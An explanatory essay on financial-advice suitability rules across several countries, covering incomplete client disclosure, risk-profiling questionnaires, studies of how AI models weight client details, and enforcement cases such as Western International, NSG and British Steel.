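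If she still won't answer, the adviser can give advice with a warning. Section 961H of the Corporations Act requires the adviser to tell her that the advice may be based on incomplete information and that she should consider whether it is appropriate for her before acting on it. ASIC's *Regulatory Guide 175* (2024) includes this warning among the "related obligations" that accompany the best-interest duty. A separate section of the Act still requires the advice to be appropriate, so the warning doesn't excuse a bad recommendation. But it leaves her to judge partly for herself whether the product suits her, and she may not realise that her credit cards are the reason it doesn't.

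The Australian government has changed its mind about the safe harbour. In 2023 it planned to remove all the steps and to support advice based on "limited, but relevant, information" (Australian Treasury, *Delivering Better Financial Outcomes*, 2023). By August 2026 it intended to remove only the broadest step, which the Australian Treasury (2026) described as a barrier to advice of limited scope. This is presumably the catch-all at the end of the list, which covers any other step that would reasonably be in the client's best interests. In Professional Planner's *Qualified support for Mulino reforms as industry sweats on the detail* (2026), the head of the life insurers' association asked for a timetable for legislation, so advisers were still working under the existing steps.

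In the US, state insurance regulators write model rules through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners. Its rule for annuities, which are insurance products that can turn a lump sum into an income, includes a form for clients who withhold information. Illinois was the 32nd state to adopt the revised rule, according to the American Council of Life Insurers.

The Illinois Department of Insurance's *Duties of Insurers and Insurance Producers* requires a seller to make reasonable efforts to obtain a client's profile before recommending an annuity. The model rule's list of profile information includes debts. If the client refuses, the seller gives her the department's *Consumer Refusal to Provide Information* form (2023). She marks whether she is refusing altogether or providing only limited information, and signs below a warning that she "may lose protections" under the state's insurance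 code.

A client who withholds information can still buy an annuity that the seller hasn't recommended if she signs a form acknowledging this. The seller then doesn't owe her the duty of care that comes with a recommendation, although the insurer must still act reasonably on what it actually knows about her. She would also lose that protection by lying, because the exceptions listed in the Insured Retirement Institute's *State Standard of Conduct Tracker* (2022) include recommendations that turn out to rest on materially inaccurate information from the client.

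The form was controversial while regulators were drafting it. ThinkAdvisor's *What If Annuity Prospects Hate All Those Questions* (2019) described industry groups asking for flexibility with customers who were in a hurry, cared about privacy or had already chosen a product online. Consumer advocates, including Birny Birnbaum of the Center for Economic Justice, feared that sellers would misuse the form. The fear was reasonable, because a seller on commission could save time and avoid a duty by encouraging clients to sign it. The Illinois rule requires insurers to have procedures for identifying "suspicious consumer refusals". A seller whose clients refuse far more often than other sellers' clients is probably causing the refusals.

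The table applies these rules to the product with the withdrawal charge and to a simple fund she could sell any day. The entries are interpretations, since no regulator has ruled on her case.

| Who is advising | May they recommend the simple fund? | May they recommend the product with the charge? |
|---|---|---|
| US broker | Possibly, if the other facts are enough | Probably not |
| EU or UK firm | Probably not | No |
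| Australian adviser | Possibly, with a warning | Probably not, even with a warning |
| US annuity seller | The annuity rule doesn't apply | Probably not, but she can buy an annuity unrecommended after signing the forms |

ESMA's treatment of partial disclosure is the most useful of these approaches because it depends on how the missing fact could affect the advice. ESMA even allows a default for some facts. When the EU began requiring firms to ask about clients' environmental and social preferences, a firm could treat an existing client as "sustainability-neutral" until it next updated her profile. That default might disappoint her, but a wrong guess about her debts could cost her thousands a year. The drawback is that if a strict firm refuses to advise her, she may make the same purchase on her own.

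### Questionnaires without an adviser

If a client refuses to disclose her debts, a human adviser can explain why they matter and ask again, but a robo-adviser usually can't. Anderson, Burns and colleagues (2017), in *SEC Division of Investment Management Issues Guidance Update for Robo-Advisers*, noted that robo-advisers may base their advice mainly or entirely on a client's answers to an online questionnaire. According to COMPLY's *SEC Issues Regulatory Compliance Guidance for Online Robo Advisers*, 175 firms were using the SEC's registration exemption for internet advisers in February 2017, and that figure probably understated the number of firms operating online.

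The SEC (2017) published staff guidance for these firms that month. According to Citibank's summary, the SEC staff thought a questionnaire might give clients nowhere to add context to their answers and leave the firm no way to ask follow-up questions or resolve inconsistencies.

SEC staff suggested that firms consider whether their questions collect enough information to support a recommendation, and whether clients will understand them, perhaps with the help of pop-up explanations. Firms should also have a way to handle contradictory answers, such as an alert that prompts the client to reconsider or a flag that sends the case to a person. Silver and Moss (2017), in *SEC Staff Issues Guidance Update on Robo-Advisers*, also raised the concern that some services let clients choose a portfolio other than the one recommended. A client could answer every question carefully and then override the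 result without learning why the recommended portfolio suited her better.

ESMA's guidelines contain nearly the same suggestions, and add that firms should consider whether clients can reach a human while filling in the form. They also give much more detail about how to write the questions. A firm shouldn't combine several topics in one question or use a layout that steers clients towards an answer.

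A firm should not rely on clients' descriptions of themselves. It should ask how much a client would be willing to lose over a given period rather than whether she is comfortable with risk, and ask about her income and outstanding loans rather than whether she can afford to invest. It can use a multiple-choice question with a right answer to test whether she understands a product. ESMA thinks people may be more likely to overestimate their knowledge when no human is involved.

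A firm can spot contradictions only if it reads a client's answers together. ESMA's examples are a client with little experience and an aggressive attitude to risk, and a cautious client with ambitious goals. Both combinations are possible, so the firm should ask the client what she meant rather than pick whichever answer suits the product.

ESMA also says that clients generally shouldn't be able to skip questions, particularly about their finances. This prevents gaps but could make the answers less reliable. If the 62-year-old can't continue without entering a figure for her debts, she may type zero. A human adviser would know that she had refused to answer, but the firm's records would show a client with no debts. A consistency check would catch this only if another of her answers contradicted it.

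European and Australian firms, like American ones, remain responsible for advice they give through software. Under Article 54, using an automated system doesn't reduce a European firm's responsibility for assessing suitability. In Australia, a person can be legally responsible for advice given through a computer program, and if nobody can identify an individual adviser, the business providing the advice is responsible.

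An AI assistant could fix much of what worried the SEC's staff, because it can ask follow-up questions, explain why debts matter, and point out inconsistent answers. But it can also recommend a portfolio without asking the client anything, whereas a questionnaire with compulsory fields won't produce one until she has filled them in.

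## Turning a client's circumstances into a recommendation

After asking about a client's age, debts and attitude to risk, an adviser still has to work out what those facts imply for the recommendation. The rules give much less guidance on this than on collecting the facts. FINRA's suitability rule lets the importance of each fact vary from case to case and provides no formula for combining them. An adviser could complete the whole form without letting the answers affect the recommendation.

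### The three suitability tests

FINRA divides its suitability duty into three tests: reasonable-basis, customer-specific and quantitative. The reasonable-basis test is mostly about the product, and a complex product takes more work to understand. A broker who recommends a product without understanding it breaks the rule, even if the product suits the customer.

The customer-specific test compares the product with one person's profile. The quantitative test applies to a series of recommended trades as a whole, because trades that each look reasonable can together harm a customer. FINRA sets no numerical limit, but it mentions the turnover rate and the cost-equity ratio as evidence of excessive trading. If an account holds 50,000 on average and the broker recommends purchases totalling 300,000 in one year, the turnover rate is 6, so the whole account has in effect been replaced six times.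 If the trading costs 10,000, the cost-equity ratio is 20 per cent, and the investments must earn 20 per cent before the customer makes anything.

Life advice can go wrong in the same way. Over a few weeks, an AI assistant might tell a user that she can afford to cut her hours, then to take out a loan for a course, then to lend her brother money. She might be able to afford any one of these but not all three. An assistant that can't see its earlier conversations with her can't notice the conflict.

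### Willing to lose money but unable to afford it

A client's risk tolerance can be much higher than their capacity for loss, as with a widow who speculates with the savings she lives on. *Assessing suitability* (2011), a review by the FCA's predecessor, the UK's Financial Services Authority, found that most advisers considered risk tolerance but many took too little account of capacity for loss.

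Suppose Martin and Paul are both 65 and retired, each have 120,000 in savings, and tell their adviser that they enjoy taking big risks. Paul's pension covers all his spending. Martin has a pension of 14,000 a year and spends 22,000, so he takes 8,000 a year from his savings. The adviser puts 90 per cent of each man's savings into shares, and share prices fall by 40 per cent.

Each man loses 43,200. Paul will leave less to his children, but his daily life doesn't change. If Martin's savings had kept pace with inflation, they would have lasted until he was 80. On the same assumption, what remains will run out when he is 74, and he will then have to live on 14,000 a year. The table shows how the same crash would affect Martin if he held fewer shares.

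| Martin's savings in shares | Loss in the crash | Savings left | Years they last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 43,200 | 76,800 | 9.6 |
| 60% | 28,800 | 91,200 | 11.4 |
| 30% | 14,400 | 105,600 | 13.2 |
| None | 0 | 120,000 | 15 |

A firm that combined Martin's willingness and capacity to take risk into one score would misjudge him. If it gave him 9 out of 10 for willingness and 1 for capacity, the average would be 5, and it might recommend a "balanced" portfolio with 60 per cent in shares. The crash would then cost him more than three years of withdrawals. Averaging lets his willingness offset his lack of a pension. It makes more sense to let capacity set the maximum risk and use willingness only to choose a level within that limit.

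The law firm RPC attended the regulator's seminar on its guidance and reported on it in *FSA suitability seminar* (2011). Officials said firms should consider a client's capacity for loss separately from their attitude to risk. An ombudsman, who decides customers' complaints, added that a key part of capacity is whether the investor could replace the losses. A 30-year-old with a salary could rebuild the 43,200 over time, but Martin probably couldn't.

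Martin can still buy the shares without a recommendation, which is one reply to the objection that this is paternalistic. RPC's *What is suitability?* raised the concern that customers would no longer be allowed to take risks beyond their capacity, whatever they wanted. A harder problem is that Martin runs out of money at 80 even with the safest portfolio. The seminar panel recognised that some clients need a certain return to reach their goals, and said that advisers may have to manage those clients' expectations. For Martin, the most useful advice may be to spend less, which isn't a recommendation about investments.

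### Questionnaires that lose the client's answers

The Financial Services Authority carried out its 2011 review because so much advice had failed to match investments to customers' attitudes to risk. It re-examined 366 client files that it had already judged unsuitable and found that 199 (54 per cent) had failed for this reason. These files don't show how common bad advice was across the market, since the regulator had partly targeted riskier firms.

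Many firms used a risk-profiling tool, which turns a customer's answers to a questionnaire into a risk category. The regulator examined 11 of these tools and found that nine had weaknesses that could give the wrong result in some circumstances. These were some of the faults it found in tools and in firms' other methods:

- A single different answer, to any question, could move a customer into a higher-risk category.
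- One firm scored "neither yes or no" as a medium appetite for risk, so a customer who understood none of the questions could come out as a medium-risk investor.
- Some tools merged attitude to risk, capacity for loss, age and the length of the investment into a single result, much like the average that misjudged Martin.
- One firm's lowest category allowed no shares and the next allowed more than half, leaving nothing for customers in between.

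Another firm required its advisers to recommend its own portfolio management service to every pension client, so even perfect information about a client would not have changed the recommendation.

The regulator also described better methods. One firm assessed attitude to risk and capacity for loss separately, and one tool highlighted conflicting answers so the adviser would discuss them with the customer. The final guidance, published in March 2011, made only minor changes to the wording of the January draft, according to Professional Adviser's *Your 30-page guide to assessing investment suitability*.

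The tools have improved since then. Rory Percival, a former FCA specialist, reviewed six of the most widely used and found better questions and clearer descriptions of risk, according to Financial Planning Today's *Ex-regulator's risk tool guide highlights limitations*. But he has called the industry's progress since 2011 disappointing, in Financial Planning Today's *Rory Percival warns*.

Michael Tertilt and Peter Scholz studied 13 robo-advisers in the spring of 2016, seven German, three American and three British. They ran large numbers of answer combinations through each questionnaire and recorded the resulting risk profiles and portfolios. They found that some questions had no effect on the client's risk category. Marc Ross (2019), in *To Advise, or Not to Advise*, a summary for investment professionals, thought that clients might find this disconcerting enough to give up on the advice.

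A firm may ask a question for reasons other than tailoring its recommendation, such as marketing or record-keeping. But a client who has typed in her income will reasonably assume that it affected the recommendation. An AI assistant creates the same impression when it asks a user five thoughtful questions before telling her to quit her job, and she can't tell from the reply whether her answers changed the advice.

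### What explains a client's portfolio

Human advisers can also collect facts without using them much. In *Retail Financial Advice*, Foerster, Linnainmaa and colleagues (2017) studied why some clients had more of their money in shares than others. They used records from four large Canadian financial institutions, covering more than 10,000 advisers and 800,000 clients.

The advisers did tailor portfolios to their clients to some extent. The least risk-tolerant clients held 40 per cent of their portfolios in shares on average and the most risk-tolerant held 80 per cent, and clients held somewhat less in shares as they approached retirement. But clients with similar profiles still held very different portfolios. All the recorded client characteristics together, including risk tolerance, age, investment horizon, income, occupation and financial knowledge, explained only 12 per cent of the variation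 in the proportion clients held in shares.

The adviser's identity alone explained 22 per cent of the variation in the proportion of their money that clients held in shares. Client and adviser together explained 30 per cent, less than the sum of their separate contributions because the two overlap. When advisers were ranked by the proportion their clients held in shares, the one three quarters of the way up was 20 percentage points above the one a quarter of the way up. A client with 100,000 to invest would therefore have 20,000 more in shares with the higher-ranked adviser.

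Cautious clients might choose cautious advisers, and the adviser's identity would then reflect a client trait missing from the records. Foerster and colleagues checked this by following clients who had to change advisers because the old one had died, retired or resigned. The clients' portfolios shifted from the old adviser's usual mix towards the new one's.

An adviser's usual mix seems to reflect how the adviser invests their own money. *Retail Financial Advice* (Foerster, Linnainmaa and colleagues, 2014), an earlier version of the study, compared advisers' portfolios with their clients' for the more than half of advisers who kept their own investments at their firm. The share of risky investments in an adviser's own portfolio was by far the strongest predictor of the share in the clients' portfolios, even after controlling for the characteristics of advisers and clients.

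This suggests that a lot of what looks like personal advice is the adviser's habit. The advice may still have been suitable, because several portfolios can suit the same person and a suitability duty lets an adviser choose any of them. The clients paid 2.5 per cent a year in total, about 1.5 percentage points more than they would have paid for a life-cycle fund, which automatically reduces its shareholding as the investor ages.

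Advisers look better in an experiment by Rumpf, Haliassos and colleagues (2024), reported in *Do Financial Advisors Have Different Beliefs than Lay People?*. Given short descriptions of fictional investors, professionals adjusted their recommendations broadly in line with portfolio theory, and did so more than lay people. The professionals' own income and risk aversion still influenced their advice. The experiment probably overstates how well advisers tailor advice in practice, because it gave them the client's details just as they made the recommendation.

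### How four GPT models used a client's details

Ross and Lo (2026), in *One Size Fits None*, ran a similar test on AI models. They invented 1,000 clients who differed in age, income, savings, debts, number of dependants, stated risk tolerance, investment timeline and other traits. Older people usually have more savings than younger ones, which makes it hard to tell whether an adviser is reacting to age or savings. Ross and Lo avoided this problem by making the main financial details almost independent of one another, so their clients included rich 25-year-olds and poor 70-year-olds.

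Four OpenAI models (GPT-4o, GPT-5.4 and the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini and GPT-5.4 Nano) were told to act as an experienced financial adviser and divide each client's money among 20 products, ranging from savings accounts to cryptocurrency. Each model also had to explain its choice, but a model can mention a client's debts in its explanation even if they had no effect on the portfolio.

Ross and Lo therefore ignored the explanations when working out which facts mattered. They grouped the products into seven types and, for each type, fitted a simpler statistical model that predicted the AI's allocation from the client's details. The simpler model shows how much each detail contributes to the prediction. They converted these contributions into shares that add up to 1, then squared the shares and added them:

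FC = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₖ²

FC stands for feature concentration, s is one detail's share of the importance, and k is the number of details. If three details have shares of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, FC is 0.64 + 0.01 + 0.01, or 0.66. If each has a share of one third, FC is 0.33. FC reaches 1 when a single detail has all the importance. The number means little unless the simpler model predicts the AI's choices well, so Ross and Lo also reported how well it predicted them.

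For GPT-4o's allocations to shares, the simpler model explained 88 per cent of the variation and FC was 0.78. Almost all of that score came from stated risk tolerance, whose importance share of 0.882 contributes 0.778 when squared. Ross and Lo call this "heuristic collapse", where the AI reduces a decision with many relevant factors to one or two of them.

The paper reports that risk tolerance accounted for 57 to 88 per cent of the predictive weight across most models. In its detailed results, however, only GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 Nano fall in that range for both shares and bonds.

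| Model | Weight of risk tolerance, shares | Same, with web search | Weight of risk tolerance, bonds | Same, with web search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88% | 81% | 74% | 75% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 69% | 62% | 58% | 54% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54% | 63% | 39% | 46% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55% | 51% | 52% | 43% |

GPT-5.4, the most capable of the four, weighted the client's circumstances more evenly. The client's liquid assets mattered most when it recommended how much to keep in cash, which is sensible. Income had very little effect on most of the models' recommendations.

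The models almost never searched the web unless Ross and Lo required it. When they did search, all four spread each client's money more widely across products, though GPT-5.4 did so only slightly. But the three GPT-5.4 models also gave different clients more similar portfolios, perhaps because they found the same articles about current products. Search cut the weight GPT-4o gave to risk tolerance from 82 to 42 per cent for cash, but barely changed it for bonds. GPT-5.4 Mini gave risk tolerance more weight after searching.

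A high concentration score is sometimes appropriate. For all four models, the amount allocated to tax-advantaged accounts depended mainly on whether the client was saving for education. These accounts included a college savings plan, and recommending one should depend almost entirely on whether the client is saving for college.

There is even a respectable argument for letting risk tolerance dominate the split between shares and safer assets. In the simplest version of portfolio theory, the best proportion to hold in shares is

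(expected return on shares above cash) ÷ (risk aversion × variance of that return)

If shares return 4 per cent a year more than cash with a standard deviation of 16 per cent, the variance is 0.0256. An investor with a risk aversion of 2 should hold 0.04 ÷ (2 × 0.0256), or 78 per cent, in shares, and one with a risk aversion of 4 should hold 39 per cent. Age and income don't appear in the formula. According to Ross and Lo, Fieberg and colleagues (2025) found the same reliance on risk tolerance across 32 models and treated it as broadly appropriate.

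However, a client who picks "aggressive" from four options, as Martin would have, hasn't measured their risk aversion. The simple formula also leaves out wages, debts and when the client needs the money. Suitability rules require advisers to consider both willingness and capacity to take risk, and Ross and Lo conclude that the models' recommendations depended almost entirely on willingness.

Their measure can't quite prove this. Debts would also have a low average weight if a good adviser ignored them for most clients but changed the advice completely for the few whose debts were dangerous. But Ross and Lo's fictional clients had debts of up to about $2 million and savings as low as zero, so capacity should have mattered often.

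The study is also limited to one company's models, all now superseded, and to fictional clients. There is no agreed correct portfolio for any of these clients, so the study can't measure how many recommendations were wrong. Ross and Lo answer that the correct portfolio, whatever it is, shouldn't depend on one fact alone.

### Tests on newer models

Risk tolerance still dominates in more recent models from other companies. *Generative AI as an Investment Advisor* (2026), a study from Bond University in Australia, gave 1,000 fictional profiles to GPT 5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 in May 2026. The models chose between portfolios with 30, 60 and 90 per cent in shares. Risk tolerance and time horizon had the most influence, and age and marital status also mattered. The profiles gave each client's income but not their savings or debts, so the study provides little evidence about capacity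 for loss.

The three models also gave different recommendations to identical clients, which resembles the effect of the adviser in Canada. *Investor risk profiles of large language models* (2026) found that each model had its own default risk profile. Llama was fairly cautious, while GPT was moderately aggressive and the least consistent. Each Canadian adviser had about 80 clients, but a popular assistant's default could affect millions of people.

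King's Business School's *AI investment advice may sacrifice returns without reducing risk* describes a study in which 190 professional advisers and nine AI models assessed the same ten fictional wealthy clients. Most of the models were too cautious, recommending safer portfolios than the professionals did, with little reduction in long-term volatility. The professionals' fees cancelled out much of their advantage in returns.

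AI advice can still be better than what people do without it. *AI Financial Advice* (Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues, 2026) asked 1,000 American adults to write their own requests for financial advice, then simulated the lives of people who followed GPT-5.2's answers. Nearly all of the simulated people invested in shares, mostly through diversified funds, and held less in shares as they aged past 45. This was closer to what economists recommend than most respondents' actual behaviour. The advice improved when the researchers replaced people's own requests with structured ones that included every relevant fact, so some of the advice's shortcomings came from what users had left out.

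*Same Person, Different Advice* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) is the most informative of the newer tests because it used real people's answers. A US government survey recorded the same households' willingness to take financial risks in 2007 and again in 2009. Among households where the same person answered both times, 41 per cent gave a different answer the second time. Bakshi and colleagues asked seven models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, how much each of 800 of these households should hold in shares, once using the 2007 answer and once using the 2009 answer, with every other fact kept the same.

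Where the answer had changed, the recommended proportion in shares moved by 24 to 35 percentage points, depending on the model. Repeating an identical request moved it by only 0.6 to 4.2 points, so randomness in the models explains little of the difference.

Some movement is reasonable, because a changed answer may reflect a real change of mind. To estimate how much, Bakshi and colleagues used a standard formula for noisy measurements:

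best estimate = m + λ(x − m), where λ = (ρ − R²) ÷ (1 − R²)

Here x is the client's answer on a scale from 1 to 4, and m is the answer predicted from their age, income and other facts. The reliability of the question, ρ, is the correlation between the two years' answers, which was 0.47. R² is the proportion of the variation in answers that those facts explain, which was 0.21. This makes λ about 0.33. If the predicted answer is 2 and the client answers 3, the best estimate of the client's real attitude is 2.33.

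By this standard, the models reacted 2.4 to 3.3 times too strongly. The estimate depends on treating the changed answers as noise, but the 2008 financial crisis fell between the two surveys, so some people had probably become more cautious for good reason. If the question is much more reliable than the surveys suggest, with ρ at 0.8, six of the seven models still overreact, by 30 to 50 per cent. In a survey of experienced American investors, *FinTech Brings a Bias from Psychology Labs to a Two-trillion-dollar Market* found that the order of the options also influenced answers to risk questions that robo-advisers commonly use.

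To see how other facts limited the effect of the answer, Bakshi and colleagues took 100 households from a later survey and gave the models every possible answer for each, from 0 to 10. Each extra point raised the recommended shareholding by 8.4 percentage points for clients under 40 and by 5.2 for those aged 60 or over, because the models capped how much older clients should hold. Advice to poorer clients moved about as much as advice to the wealthiest, so the newer models seem to limit risk by age but not by wealth. The profiles didn't include spending or pensions, so Martin's details in this form couldn't have shown a model that he was in trouble.

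Warning the models that people's answers are unreliable made the advice steadier, but also riskier for clients who had said they would take no financial risk at all. The models advised these clients to hold 22 per cent in shares, up from 4 per cent, which overrode their wishes if they meant what they said.

Asking the client worked much better. In a scripted test with 200 of the households, the client's latest answer was one step away from their previous one. When the models advised immediately, this difference moved the recommendation by an average of 33.5 percentage points. When an adviser first asked about the difference and the client said the new answer was a mistake, the recommendation moved by only 1.9 points. When the client said the change was deliberate, the models still responded fully to it. But the clients' replies were unusually clear, and because the researchers supplied the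 question, the test doesn't show that any of the models would ask it unprompted.

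## How regulators, courts and arbitrators enforced the duties

To judge whether advice was suitable, an investigator has to reconstruct a conversation that may have taken place years earlier. The client may not remember it well, and the adviser has a reason to remember it favourably. The investigator therefore relies heavily on the client profile and the written reason for the recommendation. The adviser's own firm produces both, which is a weakness.

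Bad advice can come to light at several stages, and the client can start only some of them.

| Stage | Who starts it | What the client can get |
|---|---|---|
| Supervision inside the firm | The firm | A correction, ideally before acting on the advice |
| Examination of the firm's files | The regulator | Nothing directly |
| Complaint to the firm | The client | Compensation from the firm |
| Arbitration, ombudsman or court | The client | Compensation from the firm |
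| Fine or ban | The regulator | Usually nothing, because fines normally go to the state |
| Claim against a failed firm (UK) | The client | Compensation up to a cap, funded by a levy on other firms |
| Redress scheme (UK) | The regulator | Compensation from the firm, if it still exists |

Whether a client can sue depends on the country. Regulation Best Interest gave American customers no new right to sue, so they usually take grievances against brokers to arbitration at FINRA. Arbitrators there don't normally have to explain their awards, so other brokers learn little from them about what counts as suitable. British consumers can sue a firm for losses caused by a breach of the conduct rules, but they will usually do better to go to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which is free for them. Australian clients have a similar right to sue.

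### The SEC's first best-interest lawsuit

Western International Securities, an American brokerage firm, sold $13.3 million of "L Bonds", unrated, high-risk bonds issued by GWG Holdings, between July 2020 and April 2021. An SEC examination of the firm led to an investigation, and in June 2022 the SEC sued Western and five of its brokers (SEC, 2022). It was the SEC's first lawsuit under Regulation Best Interest over the quality of a recommendation.

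The SEC could compare what GWG had published about the bonds with what the brokers should have known about their customers. GWG's prospectus described the bonds as suitable only for people "with substantial financial resources and no need for liquidity", according to Mintz's *High Risk, No Reward* (2022). The complaint described seven customers aged 54 to 79 with moderate or moderately conservative risk tolerances. None had speculation as an objective. Some had little investment experience, some had little readily available money, and some had no job. The bonds made up 8 to 33 per cent of each customer's investments.

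The SEC alleged that the brokers did not properly understand the bonds and had no reasonable basis for recommending them to these seven customers. It also alleged that Western had inadequate written policies and approved the purchases without properly weighing the risk to each customer.

Western said it had complied with the regulation. In court, the defendants argued that the regulation was too vague to give them fair notice of what "reasonable diligence" required, and the SEC failed to have that defence thrown out, The Texas Lawbook reported. The argument had some merit, because neither the regulation nor the SEC's guidance specifies how much a broker must find out. The parties settled in July 2024, before the court ruled on it.

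The SEC (2024) announced that Western agreed to pay a $160,000 penalty and give up $34,468 in commissions and fees, plus interest. Each broker agreed to pay a $12,500 penalty and give up their commissions. Neither Western nor the brokers admitted or denied the allegations. The brokers' repayments, including interest, ranged from $5,808 to $31,699, according to Stradley Ronon's *Reg BI Enforcement Cases Accelerate* (2024).

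The U.S. District Court for the Central District of California's *Final Judgment of Defendant Western International Securities, Inc* required the firm to pay the SEC a total of $196,469. That is a small sum, barely more than the roughly $187,000 in commissions and fees that Western had received, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC takes first substantive Reg BI enforcement action*. Legal costs and reputational damage aside, a firm in that position would lose money on average only if its chance of being caught were at least 95 per cent.

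The SEC can pass on such money to injured customers. But even if it passed on everything Western and the brokers paid, the total would be at most about 3 per cent of the $13.3 million customers had invested.

FINRA had also ordered Western to pay $1.5 million for failing to set up a system to detect excessive trading. Compliance Week's *All Western International Securities articles* counts this as the firm's fifth consent order with FINRA since 2019, so the earlier four evidently hadn't fixed its supervision.

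### Forms that NSG completed after the client had agreed

NSG Services was a Melbourne firm that advised on life insurance and pensions. The Federal Court of Australia's *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v NSG Services Pty Ltd* (2017) describes the firm's usual routine, which NSG admitted. An employee phoned people to offer free financial planning, and an adviser then visited them once, usually at home. The adviser took some details, recommended a product and had the client sign incomplete forms.

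The adviser often completed the forms later, sometimes including the "Client Fact Finder" meant to record the client's circumstances. For all eight clients in the case, NSG prepared the written advice only after the client had agreed to go ahead. An investigator opening one of these files would have found a profile, a recommendation and a statement of reasons, most of it written after the client had decided.

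One client, known in the judgment as Person D, earned A$95,000 a year and wanted to combine his pension accounts. He gave the adviser a statement from his main fund showing that he already had life insurance and income protection through it. Without mentioning this cover, the adviser told him to move everything to a new fund and buy both kinds of insurance there.

Person D's main fund could not be transferred, so only a smaller account moved. He had asked for one account but was left with two, each with its own fees and insurance. By the end of 2015, the A$28,904 moved to the new fund had fallen to A$17,324, mostly because of insurance premiums. His signed authority to proceed had his date of birth where the meeting date should have been, which suggests that nobody at NSG read it carefully.

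The statement Person D gave the adviser contained the most important fact, but he didn't use it. NSG's training may help explain this. Trainees memorised a script for the fact-finding interview and practised overcoming clients' reluctance to answer, but NSG didn't teach them how to turn the answers into appropriate advice.

ASIC and NSG agreed that under Australian law the best-interest duty concerns how an adviser arrives at the advice, while a separate duty requires the advice itself to be appropriate. Person D's adviser breached both. An adviser could also breach only the first, by happening to give appropriate advice without asking the client anything, or only the second, by asking every question and then giving inappropriate advice.

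NSG had repeated warnings. Five outside reviews found problems, and ASIC judged the advice inappropriate in 10 of the 11 files it inspected in 2013. The firm's own register listed 18 complaints, and each time NSG concluded that there was no reportable breach. Meanwhile, NSG set its advisers weekly sales targets, so the managers responsible for catching bad sales were also pressing advisers to sell more.

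In October 2017 the court approved an agreed penalty of A$1 million against NSG, payable in instalments over two years. ASIC's *Financial advice firm to pay $1 million penalty* (2017) called it the first civil penalty against a licensed firm for breaching the best-interest duty. ASIC also banned two of the advisers, who appealed. The penalty was about 12 per cent of the A$8.2 million in commissions that NSG reported for the year to June 2014.

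The civil penalties in the Federal Court of Australia's *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v Golden Financial Group Pty Ltd* (2017) went to the Australian government. The court's orders against the company, formerly NSG, included no compensation for any of the eight clients, although one adviser had earlier used his own money to refund a client's fees and cover lost investment income. The judge quoted earlier authority that civil penalties exist to make breaking the law too expensive to repeat. On that view, clients have to pursue compensation separately.

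### British Steel: from advice to redress

The British Steel pension transfers went through every British stage in the table, including a redress scheme. When the company restructured its pension scheme in 2017, members had to decide by 22 December whether to move to a new company scheme or stay in the old one, which was passing to the fund that rescues failed pension schemes. Either choice would give them a guaranteed income for life. They could also give up the guarantee, move a lump sum into a personal pension and bear the investment risk. About 7,700 members transferred after taking advice, and the FCA later estimated that almost half of the advice was unsuitable.

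Records mattered more in cases about giving up a guaranteed pension than in most suitability cases. The FCA's guidance was that advisers should presume giving one up was unsuitable unless they could clearly demonstrate otherwise "on contemporary evidence", so a gap in the file counted against the adviser.

Between 2015 and 2017, one firm, Pembrokeshire Mortgage Centre, advised 420 people on leaving guaranteed pensions, about two thirds of them members of the British Steel scheme. It advised 403 of them to transfer, and the other 17 transferred against its advice. The firm advised 46 people in all of 2016 and later, at its busiest, about 65 a month.

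The FCA's *Final Notice* (2022) describes one client whose child needed long-term care and depended on them completely. The firm recorded this client as a low-risk investor with limited capacity for loss, but advised them to give up the guarantee. The firm's own profile of this client was the best evidence against it. Another client, a steelworker of more than 30 years, wanted to retire early and travel with a spouse recovering from cancer. The firm hadn't established what income they would need or what the travel would cost.

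The FCA requested a sample of 20 of the firm's files and found necessary information missing from 13. Most often, the firm had not found out what the client expected to spend in retirement. Without knowing that, an adviser can't judge whether the client can do without a guaranteed income. Under the rules, the firm should have made no recommendation in those 13 cases.

The FCA fined the firm £2.35 million and banned the adviser responsible, Lee Morgan. But the firm had gone into liquidation in 2020, and the FCA put other creditors, including clients, ahead of its fine. By August 2022 the Financial Services Compensation Scheme, which pays clients of failed firms, had paid £12.7 million on 196 claims. In 78 of these, the client's loss reached the £85,000 cap. Without the cap the scheme would have paid about £14.2 million, so those 78 clients lost an average of roughly £19,000 that it did not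 cover.

Clients of another failed firm, Estate Matters Financial, did worse. According to the FCA, the compensation scheme had paid them £1.75 million by June 2023 on claims worth £4.54 million, or 39p in the pound. The adviser, Paul Steel, agreed to contribute £850,000, nearly everything he had left.

### Waiting for clients to complain

From January 2018 the FCA encouraged former British Steel members to complain to their advisers. It wrote to them in three successive years and held local events, but by 2021 many still hadn't complained. The FCA's *British Steel Pension Scheme transfers* (2024) gives two common reasons: people didn't know whether their advice had been bad, and they felt uncomfortable complaining to the person who gave it. One member told the FCA that a complaint "would put me in an awkward position with my adviser".

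People who complained usually won. The ombudsman received just under 1,500 complaints before the redress scheme began. It passed on the cases involving failed firms, set aside a few outside its remit, and upheld 86 per cent of the rest. That rate can't be applied to everyone who transferred, since people with a good case were probably more likely to complain, but it suggests that many who didn't complain would have won too.

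In 2022 the FCA announced a redress scheme that did not require clients to complain first. Firms had to review their own British Steel advice, work out what they owed and make offers by early 2024, more than six years after most of the transfers. They rated 49 per cent of the advice unsuitable, close to what the FCA had expected. Clients could still challenge the result, and the ombudsman upheld 55 per cent of the 344 complaints it had resolved by April 2024.

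The different routes produced offers of about £106 million to at least 1,870 people.

| Route | Who paid | Amount offered |
|---|---|---|
| Review of advice by an independent expert | Advisers' firms | £19.3m |
| Complaints to the ombudsman | Advisers' firms | At least £8.4m |
| Claims against failed firms, before the redress scheme | Levy on other firms | £69.7m |
| Redress scheme, surviving firms | Advisers' firms | £3.8m |
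| Redress scheme, failed firms | Levy on other firms | £5.0m |

About 70 per cent of the money therefore came from firms that hadn't given the advice. This is better than leaving steelworkers with nothing, but it weakens the deterrent. A small firm can collect fees on hundreds of risky transfers, close when the claims arrive and leave its competitors to pay them.

The redress scheme itself paid far less than the FCA had initially estimated, £8.7 million instead of £50 million, according to Pensions Age's *Former BSPS members left 'disappointed' as FCA redress scheme pays out £8.7m*. The main reason was the way firms had to calculate losses:

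redress = cost of buying the lost pension today − value of the client's pension pot today

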